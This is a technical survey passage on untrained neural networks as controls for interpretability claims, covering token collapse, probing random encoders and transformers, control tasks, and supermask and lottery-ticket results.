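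| Value of s in each layer | Average cosine after 12 layers | After 48 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 1/9 | 0.282 | 0.946 |
| 1 divided by the number of layers | 0.225 | 0.230 |

The top row corresponds to a network with skip connections but no scaling of the blocks' outputs. Noci and colleagues proved that the cosine tends to 1 in this case. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) also describes random transformers whose tokens are almost perfectly correlated after 12 layers. The bottom row corresponds to the remedy that Noci and colleagues proposed, which multiplies each block's output by 1/√L in a network with L layers. The cosine then stays below 1 at any depth. Their proof assumes uniform attention and linear MLP blocks, and omits normalization.

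The middle row uses a standard initialization from *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies language models in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, and for long sequences its formula reduces to the same growth rule. In an untrained 48-layer model, the formula predicted the direction and approximate size of the increase in similarity, but not the exact values. Subtracting the plain average from the attention weights removed most of the increase, which is good evidence that averaging causes it. The MLP blocks reduced the similarity by at most about 0.01 per layer.

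It might seem that fresh random weights in every layer would scramble the tokens and stop them from clustering. Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026), in *Homogenized Transformers*, proved that clustering can occur anyway. They took the limit of many attention layers that each make a small change, with normalization after each one. When attention is close to uniform and the vectors have many components, the average overlap u between tokens follows

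du/dt = u(1 − u)

where t is depth on a suitable scale. Under this equation u/(1 − u) grows as e^t, which is the continuous version of the rule behind the table. Clustering is much slower when scores are large, because different tokens then attend to different targets.

Layer normalization affects collapse in networks with skip connections. Dong and colleagues concluded that it plays no role, since rescaling vectors cannot restore differences that attention has removed, but that is correct only for pure attention. In a post-norm network with skip connections, s is the same in every layer, so ρ/(1 − ρ) grows exponentially with depth. In a pre-norm network, the residual stream grows while the attention output doesn't, so s falls roughly as 1/l and the ratio grows only as a power of depth. Noci and colleagues observed slower growth with pre-norm in their simulations, and Giorlandino and Goldt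 predicted that collapse would occur much later.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) traces a separate form of collapse, which worsens with context length, to a gap between the two largest eigenvalues of a random attention matrix. Dropout, which deletes random activations during training, counteracts collapse, and *Transformers Get Stable* found that it keeps the correlation below 1. But a lower correlation does not show that more of the input survived, because, as Fernandez Sarmiento points out, independent dropout masks separate even two copies of the same signal.

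Tokens can have a high cosine similarity without losing information. In the simple model, the individual parts of the tokens are unchanged even when the cosine reaches 0.998, and subtracting the average token recovers them, so a probe could still identify the tokens. In a pure attention network, however, the differences between tokens shrink toward zero.

Collapse also interferes with training. Noci and colleagues proved that if the tokens are identical and attention is uniform, the query and key weights receive no gradient. Giorlandino and Goldt trained 60-layer BERT-style models on TinyStories, a dataset of short children's stories, and the models that started in a collapsed state failed to learn. A transformer that trained successfully is therefore unlikely to have been fully collapsed at initialization.

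### How a causal mask reveals position

Most language models use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Under uniform attention, the token at position i gives each of the i visible tokens a weight of 1/i. Wang and colleagues used these weights in their 2026 analysis of collapse. Because these weights depend on i, a random transformer's activations contain information about position even without position embeddings.

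At position i, the attention output is the average of the first i value vectors. If these vectors are independent with mean zero and an average squared length of 1, the squared length of their average contains i terms of average size 1/i², and the cross terms cancel on average, so the expected total is 1/i. The output's variance, meaning its expected squared length, is therefore a quarter as large at position 4 as at position 1, and a hundredth as large at position 100. This holds whatever the words are. Without the causal mask, every token would average over the same set, and shuffling the words would only shuffle the outputs.

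A linear probe cannot read this variance directly, because the attention output averages to zero at every position. Random ReLU units can make it readable, since their average output is proportional to the size of their input. With 768 independent components, the squared length of the attention output varies by about 5 percent from text to text, while its average differs between positions i and i + 1 by a fraction of about 1/i. Neighboring positions are therefore hard to separate beyond about position 20, although positions farther apart can still be distinguished. Adding the attention output to a much larger residual stream weakens the signal further.

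The directions of the outputs also encode position. The cosine between the attention outputs at positions i and j, for i < j, is about √(i/j). It is 0.5 for positions 10 and 40 but 0.995 for positions 100 and 101, because two long averages over nearly the same tokens are almost identical.

If every text starts with the same special token, even a linear probe can recover position. That token's value vector has weight 1/i in the average at position i, so the probe only needs to measure the average's component along that vector. The other tokens' chance overlap with it is about 1/√(768i), which is smaller than 1/i until roughly position 768.

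Real words repeat and their vectors share a common component, so the variance levels off above zero instead of falling as 1/i. Giorlandino and Goldt also note that early tokens in a causal model have a different geometry from later ones because they have so little context. Collapse therefore appears only among the later tokens.

### Different prompts almost surely stay different

Averaging makes activations similar but almost never exactly equal. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, with probability 1 over the random initial parameters, a causal transformer language model is injective, meaning that any two different prompts produce different activations at the last token. This holds at initialization and after any finite number of gradient descent steps, including steps on small batches.

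The theorem requires a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and at least one attention head per block. Every component must be real-analytic, which means it equals a convergent power series near each point. The activation functions tanh and GELU qualify, but ReLU doesn't, because it has a kink at zero. The initial parameters must come from a distribution with a density, and the training step size must be between 0 and 1. As stated, the theorem doesn't cover a model whose biases all start at exactly zero, and rounding the weights to save memory can break its assumptions.

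The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their activations as a function of the parameters. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. To rule out the first case, the proof needs just one parameter setting that gives the prompts different activations. If the prompts differ in their last token, switching off the blocks works because only the embeddings then matter. If they differ earlier, setting one head to attend almost entirely to the first mismatch works. The parameters that give both prompts the same activations therefore have no volume, so a random draw has zero probability of selecting them. Because there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, the same draw separates all of them with probability one.

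Nikolaou and colleagues showed that, outside a negligible set of starting points, a gradient step during training cannot map a region of positive volume to a set of zero volume. The parameters therefore still have a density after each step, and the probability of a collision remains zero.

They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions. Their algorithm, SIPIT, reconstructs a prompt exactly from the activations at every position in a layer. At each position, it tries vocabulary tokens until one reproduces the recorded activation. The theorem implies that the last token's activation alone is enough in principle, but they leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

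The theorem sets no minimum distance between activations. In the pure attention example, a fourth layer would reduce the bound on R to about 4 × 10⁻²⁵. Differences that small can be nonzero in exact arithmetic but disappear when a computer rounds its numbers.

Injectivity also guarantees only that information is present, not that it is readable or that the network uses it. For example, reading out whether a prompt contains an even number of vowels might require a table with an entry for every possible prompt. Injectivity does matter for proofs about alignment maps, which match a network's hidden states to the variables of a proposed algorithm, because a sufficiently flexible map can use any difference between activations.

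### What the theory predicts about a trained transformer

A pre-norm transformer of ordinary depth should keep a substantial part of each token's embedding in its late layers unless training removes it. Probes on those layers should therefore succeed for the token's identity and anything else the embedding encodes. Similar prompts should have similar activations, activations of tokens in the same text should share a large common component, and early positions should be distinguishable from late ones. None of these findings would by itself show that the model had learned anything in its attention or MLP weights.

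The theory also predicts that each position carries some information about its context. Near-uniform attention adds a randomly transformed average of the preceding tokens to each position, so a word that appears k times among i tokens contributes with weight k/i. We can probe for that contribution in the same way as for the special first token. A probe on an untrained transformer's last token should therefore recover the topic of a text, and its sentiment to the extent that word choice reveals it.

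Random transformers preserve word order less well. Without position embeddings, one layer of uniform causal attention gives the same output at the final period of "dog bites man." and "man bites dog." A second layer makes the outputs differ slightly, because the first-layer averages at earlier positions differ between the two sentences. Averaging over those positions gives more weight to words near the start.

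The theory gives no reason to expect a random network to contain a head that finds the right name in a sentence and copies it, or an MLP block that greatly amplifies the difference made by the word "not". A random head may favor certain tokens, but a new draw of the weights would change which ones. Random averaging therefore does not explain a head's preference that is consistent across training runs and matches what the task requires.

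## Experiments that read information out of untrained networks

The theory predicts that probes on untrained networks should often succeed. To test this, researchers freeze a random network, train only a readout on its activations, and repeat the procedure on a trained network of the same design. Engineers had used frozen random networks for decades to build classifiers that took little compute to train before interpretability researchers adopted them as a control.

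### Random encoders, 1961 to 2019

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, trace the idea to perceptrons of 1961 whose first layer had fixed random weights. In 1965, Thomas Cover gave a reason to expect it to work. Classes that a linear classifier cannot separate in a few dimensions are more likely to become separable after a nonlinear map into many dimensions. Echo state networks, which Herbert Jaeger described in 2001, apply the same method to sequences. They are random recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time while updating an internal state, and engineers train only their output weights. For images, Wieting and Kiela cite Jarrett and colleagues (2009) and Saxe and colleagues (2011) as evidence that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every location in their input, do well with random weights.

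The detailed comparisons for language date from 2018. In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) tested sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into one vector of fixed size, including an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) and a convolutional network. All used the same pretrained word embeddings, so "untrained" describes only the layers above the embeddings. The trained versions in the table had learned to translate English into French. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

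| Property of the sentence | Most common answer | Averaged embeddings | LSTM, untrained | LSTM, trained | Convolutional, untrained | Convolutional, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words it contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | 17.1 | 41.3 |
| Length | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 90.3 | 84.8 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 78.2 | 87.9 |
| Subject singular or plural | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 72.2 | 88.8 |
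| Top-level grammatical structure | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 47.5 | 77.6 |
| Two neighboring words swapped | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 62.0 | 67.9 |
| Two clauses swapped | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 59.6 | 72.0 |

The untrained LSTM matched the trained one on tense and beat it by 30 points at identifying words. Training helped most with grammatical structure. The two untrained encoders also differed greatly from each other, so a null model is informative only if it has the same architecture as the network being studied.

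Wieting and Kiela measured how much training an encoder improves its performance on practical tasks such as classifying reviews. Across ten tasks, the trained encoder InferSent beat the best random encoder by 1.7 points on average. SkipThought, which took about a month to train, did 0.4 points worse than the best random encoder, although it used older word embeddings. The random encoders did well partly because they had many dimensions. Projecting 300-dimensional embeddings into 4,096 random dimensions before pooling raised accuracy at classifying questions from 81.5 to 88.8 percent. An untrained baseline should therefore have as many dimensions as the trained network.

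In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) randomized the word embeddings too. They trained classifiers to predict each word's part of speech and its supertag, a finer grammatical category with 1,327 possible values. The table compares the first layer of an untrained LSTM with the first layer of a language model trained on 63 million sentences, in percent.

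| Task and share of labeled sentences used | Most common tag for each word | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertag, 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| Supertag, 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertag, 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

When the classifier was trained on all the labels, the untrained network came within 3 points of the trained one on parts of speech, but with 1 percent of the labels it fell 20 points behind and did worse than a lookup table of words. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the classifier was memorizing combinations of neighboring words and their tags, which takes many examples. To test this, they trained classifiers to identify a nearby word from a single hidden state. The classifiers did better with hidden states from the untrained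 LSTMs than with those from any trained model.

### Where the readable information comes from

The lookup table shows how much token identity contributes. Random embeddings only identify each word by giving it a distinct vector, and a probe can learn from its labels that the vector for "dog" goes with "noun". The untrained LSTM also mixes in the neighboring words, which explains why it scored 14 points higher than the lookup table on supertags.

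Pretrained embeddings contribute a second kind of information. They place similar words close together, so a probe can generalize to words it never saw in training. Conneau and colleagues used different verbs to determine the tense label in the training and test sentences, yet averaged embeddings still predicted tense correctly 89.1 percent of the time. Repetition of the same tense within sentences also helped, since the main verb's tense was the most common tense in 95.2 percent of the test sentences.

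Averaging discards word order, so averaged embeddings detect swapped words or clauses little better than chance. A random recurrent network retains some of the order because it multiplies its state by the same random matrix at every step. A word from three steps back has passed through that matrix more times than a word from one step back, so its effect on the state depends on its position. In Wieting and Kiela's tests, a random projection without recurrence detected swapped words 49.8 percent of the time, and a random echo state network 62.9 percent. Of two trained encoders, InferSent did worse than the echo state network, at 57.3 percent, and SkipThought did better, at 69.4 percent.

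In 2018, Conneau and colleagues' untrained LSTM scored 73.3 percent at detecting whether a sentence contained a replaced word, and they suggested that an architectural bias was responsible. Wieting and Kiela's random LSTM scored 49.7 percent on the same task, which is no better than guessing. Details of the setup, such as how the encoder pools its states, probably matter more here than anything general about LSTMs.

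Architecture also determines which parts of the input a unit can combine. The convolutional encoder had eight layers with filters three words wide, so a unit in the last layer could draw on 17 neighboring words. Because the same filters apply at every position, a phrase produces a similar response wherever it occurs, and a readout doesn't have to learn it separately for each position. Pooling adds information about sentence length, because both encoders in the table keep each unit's largest value across the sentence, which tends to be larger in longer sentences. For comparison, the largest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.87, while the largest of five averages 1.16.

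These effects can look like a learned division of labor between layers. In Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTMs, the first layer was better for identifying adjacent words, and the second was better for identifying more distant ones. The first layer was also better for identifying parts of speech, as it was in most of the trained models. Researchers who find that low layers handle local information and high layers handle wider context therefore need to compare against an untrained network before attributing the pattern to learning.

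Recent work on language models adds the raw input as a further baseline. In *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests models on signals from industrial machines, an untrained network decoded one fault property with a score of 0.84, and simple statistics of the signal scored 0.83 with no network at all. The trained model did no better. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) probed eight pretrained models for two geometric properties and found a different result for each:

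- For one property, the pretrained models scored between 0.718 and 0.739 and their random versions between 0.676 and 0.690, so most of the readable information was there without training.
- For the other, pretraining added between 0.174 and 0.220. A linear classifier on the raw numbers scored 0.372 and a nonlinear one about 0.70, so pretraining had made information that was already in the input accessible to a linear probe.

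### Single units that look selective

Researchers can also search for individual units that respond to a category. In 2021, Gwangsu Kim and colleagues reported units in an untrained convolutional network that responded most to a particular number of dots. In work led by Seungdae Baek, the same group reported units selective for faces.

Random weights could make a unit respond most strongly to a particular number of dots. Suppose one unit's activation is n, the number of dots in an image, and another's is √n, because its response levels off as dots fill the image. If a unit in the next layer happens to have weights of −1 and 4 on these two, it computes 4√n − n. This gives 3 for one dot, 4 for four dots, 3 for nine and 0 for sixteen, so the unit appears to detect "four". Changing the weight of 4 to 6 moves the peak to nine. A large random layer contains many such combinations, so a search will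 find units that peak at different numbers.

A search over many units also produces accidental matches. If 10,000 units have no relation to a category, about 500 will pass a test at the 5 percent level. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* deliberately did not correct for this when it tested directions in a random BERT's activations for correlation with sentiment, and some passed. Retesting on new inputs would eliminate most accidental matches but not the unit that prefers four dots, whose tuning is real. Since such tuning can arise without training, the evidence for learning has to come from trained networks having more such units, or more sharply tuned ones.

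Meaningful word categories seem harder to obtain this way. *The Signs Were Always There* ran an unsupervised search for features on random versions of three language models, with up to 200 candidates in each. The search found no features in two of the models and one in the third. That feature responded to "widely", "itched", "installed" and "EqualTo".

### Sentiment, parts of speech and place coordinates

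Most of these comparisons used one or a few random networks. The Dead Salmons paper ran three probing experiments with 100 random networks each, and tested whether the trained network's probe scored higher than the random networks' probes would by chance. All three experiments used ten-fold cross-validation, which scores each probe on examples it wasn't trained on.

The sentiment experiment used 1,000 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged each BERT layer's activations over the tokens in a sentence. A linear probe then used these averages to predict whether the sentence was positive or negative. No pretrained layer gave clearly better predictions than the re-randomized networks. However, each probe had only 900 training sentences for 768 activations, so the test could easily have missed a modest gain from pretraining.

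The part-of-speech experiment used one logistic regression per layer to probe individual tokens in 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a collection of labeled news text. Only the middle layers of the trained network did clearly better than the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat guessing. Token embeddings already reveal much about parts of speech, so the paper suggests that a property a linear probe cannot read from the tokens would make a useful contrast.

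In the third experiment, ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large weights, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's activations on their names. The trained embeddings alone gave an R² (the share of variation predicted) of about 0.45, and random blocks lowered it to about 0.38. The pretrained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the last layers, this small gain was about 25 standard deviations because the scores of the 100 random networks varied so little.

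The two figures for places are baselines for different claims. A trained layer with an R² of 0.42, for example, would score above the random blocks but below the embeddings. That would show that training had made the blocks preserve location better than random ones do, but not that the blocks had made location easier to read than it was at the input.

### Control tasks and capacity-limited probes

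A probe can also get a high score by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a control task that gives each distinct word a random tag, so that "dog" might have tag 17 in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can only succeed by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

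A linear probe and an MLP probe on ELMo, an LSTM language model, tagged parts of speech about equally well, with accuracies of 97.2 and 97.3 percent. On the control task they scored 71.2 and 92.8 percent, so the MLP's slightly higher tagging accuracy came with far more memorization. The MLP also often labeled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name. Hewitt and Liang suggest that it detected the plural ending and the proper name separately and combined them itself.

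The remedy is to limit the probe's capacity. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy on the control task to 80.6 percent but reduced its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Penalizing large weights also worked at some settings. For part-of-speech tagging, so did training the probe on fewer examples, which is how Zhang and Bowman's study distinguished the untrained LSTM from trained ones. Dropout, the most popular method at the time, did not reliably help.

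Control tasks can also reveal differences that accuracy hides. Hewitt and Liang ran linear probes on both ELMo layers and on an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's trained word embeddings:

| Network | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

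A probe on ELMo's second layer is barely more accurate than one on an untrained LSTM. The second layer's lower control accuracy shows that word identity was harder to read there, so its probe must have relied more on grammatical structure that ELMo had learned. However, the untrained LSTM also has a selectivity of 20.6, because the trained embeddings already group words by their grammar, which helps with real tags but not with random ones. Positive selectivity therefore does not by itself show that a network learned anything.

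The table also bears on an objection from *Probing via Prompting* (2022). Using control tasks assumes that the probe alone determines control accuracy. If so, the score should be the same whatever network the probe reads, but it ranged from 65.2 to 75.7 percent with the same kind of probe. The 2022 paper's prompt-based method reached 74.48 percent on a control task, which made it appear the least selective of the methods compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Selectivity depends on both the probe and the network, and one can't tell from a low value which of them is responsible.

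A control task has to account for the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer. Inserting states from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing position. One control therefore assigned a random label to each position, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than the shuffled-label control.

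Capacity limits and control tasks address memorization by the probe, but they can't remove information that the input or the embeddings already make easy to read. The place-name probe, a penalized linear regression, still recovered coordinates through random blocks. Limiting a probe can also hide real structure. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) notes that linear probes can fail even on linear representations when a network packs many features into shared dimensions. In *Learning to Read Out*, a study of how language models develop, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore combined several controls. They trained one probe on the untrained model to check for structure from the architecture, one on the prompt's tokens alone to check for clues in the text, and one on random numbers to check for overfitting.

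### From "decodable" to "computed": a test case

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test of whether a successful probe shows that the network computes the probed property. The paper studies whether a language model can report which part of its processing someone has disturbed. The experimenters gave nine numbered sentences to OLMo 3 32B, an open model with public training checkpoints. At every token of one sentence, they added a vector four times as long as a typical activation to the residual stream after the first block. The model then had to say which sentence they had altered, and a linear probe predicted the altered sentence from the last token's activation at layer 24.

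The probe was right 98.3 percent of the time after the model had trained on 8.4 billion tokens, and 37.2 percent of the time before any training. Guessing gives 11.1 percent, and the probe scored 11.3 percent on the untrained model when the experimenters shuffled the labels. About 30 percent of the probe's gain over guessing was therefore already there in the random network, so only the rest could reflect the model learning to keep track of disturbances.

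Rubin and colleagues also removed the instructions and the question, and tested three random networks with a stronger disturbance. Probes still located the disturbance 31.5 percent of the time just after the list and 21.5 percent of the time 256 tokens later. Causal attention plausibly explains this, because every later token averages in some of the disturbance. An earlier sentence has more tokens after it, so the trace that reaches the end should depend on where the disturbance started.

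After 8.4 billion training tokens, the probe was nearly perfect, but the model itself answered correctly 11.1 percent of the time, the same as guessing. The finished base model answered correctly 89.6 percent of the time, and the probe's accuracy was 99.1 percent. When the disturbance came after a later block, the finished model's accuracy fell to 37.7 percent.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, separates three claims that a successful probe might support. Weak decodability means the probe works on new examples of the same kind. Strong decodability means it keeps working, without retraining, after a change to the inputs that determine the property. Steerability means the model uses the signal in its decisions. The location signal in OLMo meets the weak standard. Strong decodability is doubtful, because fixed probes lost accuracy when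 the text or numbering changed. Rubin and colleagues also did not show that the model's answers depend on the features the probe reads.

In the random network, the probe's ability to decode the location does not show that the network computed it. Attention carried a trace of the disturbance forward, and the probe learned from labeled examples to convert that trace into a sentence number. There is good evidence that the finished model computes the location, but it comes from the model's answers, 89.6 percent of which were correct, rather than from the probe, which was almost as accurate at a stage when the model could not answer at all.

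## Experiments that find working subnetworks in random weights

A probe can read information out of a random network, but the network itself performs no task. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups got random networks to classify images or translate sentences by deleting selected weights and leaving the rest unchanged. A binary mask records which weights to keep. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) introduced the name "supermask" for a mask that makes an untrained network perform above chance. Circuit research also looks for a small part of a network that can perform a task alone, so the supermask results bear on how much of a working subnetwork existed before the search and how much the search created.

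### How to learn a supermask

In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin found that large networks contain small subnetworks that train well from their original random weights. They called these subnetworks "winning lottery tickets". Zhou and colleagues measured how such subnetworks perform before any further training.

Zhou and colleagues made their simplest mask from a trained copy of the network. They kept the weights that were large after training and had not changed sign, returned them to their initial random values, and set the others to zero. This gave about 80 percent accuracy on MNIST and 24 percent on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10 percent. The mask was the only information taken from the trained network. They describe masking as a kind of training because weights that end up small have often moved toward zero during training, and setting them to zero moves them further in the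 same direction.

They then learned masks directly. Each weight had a trainable probability of staying in the network, and each forward pass drew a new mask from these probabilities. Gradient descent adjusted the probabilities to reduce classification errors, while the weights stayed frozen. In some runs they also scaled up the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

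| Task and network | Simple rule | Learned mask | Learned mask with rescaling | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 79.3 | 95.3 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | 23.7 | 65.4 | 71.7 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 convolutional layers | 24.0 | 65.3 | 76.3 | 78.3 |

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, replaced the random draws with an algorithm called edge-popup, which gives every weight a score and keeps a fixed percentage of each layer's weights, those with the highest scores. After each batch of examples, it raises a weight's score if that weight's contribution would reduce the error and lowers it otherwise. It updates the scores of deleted weights too, so they can return.

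Suppose a unit receives three activations of 1 through weights of 0.5, 0.8 and −0.3. The algorithm keeps two of the weights, and the unit's input should be 0.2. The first selection is 0.5 and 0.8, which add up to 1.3, or 1.1 too much. If the error is half the squared difference, its gradient is 1.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each score changes by −0.11 times the weight:

| Weight | Score before | Change | Score after |
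|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | −0.055 | 0.945 |
| 0.8 | 0.900 | −0.088 | 0.812 |
| −0.3 | 0.800 | +0.033 | 0.833 |

The weight −0.3 now ranks above the weight 0.8, so the algorithm keeps 0.5 and −0.3, which add up to 0.2. This removes the error without changing any weights, using the same kind of gradient as ordinary training.

### Masked random networks on ImageNet and translation

Ramanujan and colleagues applied edge-popup to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used ResNets, deep image networks with skip connections. A subnetwork with 30 percent of the weights of a random Wide ResNet-50 reached 73.3 percent accuracy, the same as a trained ResNet-34 of similar size. The match required the wide version, which has 69 million weights to choose from. A subnetwork of a standard random ResNet-50 reached 68.6 percent, compared with 76.1 percent for a ResNet-50 after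 ordinary training. The random networks in these experiments also had weights with random signs but a constant magnitude within each layer. With normally distributed weights, the subnetwork of the wide version reached 68.0 percent.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy was highest when edge-popup kept between 30 and 70 percent of the weights. Keeping all of them leaves the random network unchanged, and the number of possible subnetworks is largest at 50 percent. Accuracy also rose when Ramanujan and colleagues gave edge-popup more weights to choose from by widening the original network, while keeping the number of weights in the final subnetwork the same.

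*What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to translation. The model applies one randomly weighted transformer layer repeatedly, with a different mask each time. With half the weights kept, it scored 29.45 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, on a German-to-English test and 17.29 on a larger English-to-German one. Fully trained transformers scored 34.66 and 27.51. Doubling the masked model's width and adding pretrained embeddings raised its scores to 34.14 and 25.24, so part of that improvement came from ordinary training.

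### Why a random network contains almost any smaller network

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai et al., 2020) proved the first strong lottery ticket theorem. Under this theorem, a sufficiently wide random network very probably contains a subnetwork that computes nearly the same function as a given target network. The random network must be twice as deep as the target, and the required width grows polynomially with the target's size and the desired precision.

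The proof relies on finding random weights close to each target weight. If we draw numbers uniformly between −1 and 1, it takes about 100 draws on average to find one within 0.01 of the target, and each further decimal place takes ten times as many. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) reduced the number of draws by approximating each target with a sum of several random numbers.

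Suppose the target weight is 0.37 and the random numbers are 0.82, 0.56, 0.29, −0.14 and −0.61. The closest single number is 0.29, which is off by 0.08, but 0.82 + 0.29 − 0.14 − 0.61 is 0.36, which is off by 0.01. Five numbers have 32 subsets, and each additional number doubles the count. Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore takes about twice as many random numbers, while matching single numbers would take 100 times as many.

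To build this into a network, Pensia and colleagues replaced each connection in the target with many parallel paths through an extra hidden layer, which doubles the depth. Each path multiplies its input by two random weights, and the next layer adds up the results, so deleting paths selects which weight products are included in the sum. Because ReLU blocks negative values, separate groups of paths handle positive and negative inputs. The random network needs to be wider than the target only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the target's size and precision.

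One experiment tested the subset-sum step on a trained network with 397,000 weights that scored 97.19 percent on MNIST. For each weight, a solver chose from about 21 random numbers a subset whose sum approximated the weight. The resulting network had the same accuracy. Because the solver worked from the trained weights, all the information about digits came from the earlier training.

The theorem also guarantees that a single random network contains approximations of every target network of a given size. If it contains a good digit classifier, it also contains one that labels every 3 as a 7. The random weights don't favor the correct classifier, so the information about which one is correct has to come from the choice of mask.

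Pensia and colleagues used a counting argument to show that their construction is close to optimal for networks with few layers. A network with n weights has 2ⁿ masks, and each mask gives one function. Approximating every target therefore requires at least as many masks as distinguishable targets. For a linear layer with d inputs and d outputs, the random network needs at least on the order of d² · log(1/ε) weights, where ε is the permitted error.

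### Recent work on finding masks

*The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) extends the theory to attention, but proving that a good mask exists doesn't provide a way to find it. Malach and colleagues showed that finding the best mask is computationally hard in the worst case. One recent search method, from *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026), replaces on-or-off choices with continuous gates during the search.

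*Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026) addresses a practical weakness of edge-popup: the user must choose how many weights to keep in each layer. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures in ten classes, edge-popup's accuracy ranged from 18.6 to 84.4 percent depending on this choice. The paper's method adds spare scores that belong to no weight and keeps the top half of the combined list, so the number of weights kept in each layer depends on how many rank above the spare scores.

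The new method reached 82.7 percent accuracy after deleting 81 percent of the weights. When both methods deleted 90 percent, it reached 78.0 percent and edge-popup 77.7 percent, so its main benefit is that it needs less tuning. When Christopherson and colleagues trained the weights that remained after double-scoring, accuracy rose only from 82.5 to 83.4 percent, so choosing the mask had already achieved most of the accuracy that training could reach. They have not tested the method on transformers.

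### Training only the embeddings

A random network can also perform a task if we change how its inputs and outputs are encoded and leave all its internal weights in place. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the attention and MLP blocks of two-layer transformers at their random values. They trained only the token embeddings, the position embeddings and the final matrix that produces the logits. The models learned four tasks:

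- Modular addition: add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 199.
- Needle in a haystack: read up to 30 pairs of markers and values, then give the value that belongs to a queried marker.
- Decimal addition: add two ten-digit numbers.
- Parenthesis balancing: decide whether a sequence of up to 60 parentheses is balanced.

The table gives the median test accuracy over ten runs, in percent. Width is the number of components in each token's vector.

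| Task | Random blocks, width 1,024 | Random blocks, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 | Random blocks, width 1,024, only the final matrix trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100.0 | 1.3 | 97.2 | 0.4 |
| Needle in a haystack | 100.0 | 7.5 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Decimal addition | 100.0 | 26.6 | 67.5 | 27.3 |
| Parenthesis balancing | 100.0 | 87.3 | 100.0 | 92.3 |

The setup in the last column is closest to probing, because it leaves the inputs unchanged and trains only a linear readout. Training the readout alone was far from sufficient to solve three of the tasks. Parenthesis balancing is weaker evidence than the other tasks, since a model whose attention only added up the preceding tokens reached 97.3 percent.

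Training the embeddings helps because a head's attention scores depend on the tokens' vectors as well as on its weights. If training can move those vectors freely, it can raise the scores for pairs of tokens that need to interact. In the needle task, this led first-layer heads to attend from each value to its marker, and second-layer heads to attend from the query to the matching value. Fully trained models use similar heads, called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it.

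A researcher who found this pattern could correctly conclude that the model had learned to look up values, but not that training had shaped the heads. For modular addition, the learned embeddings arranged the numbers in a circle, as they do in fully trained models, and two other measurements matched a known algorithm for the task.

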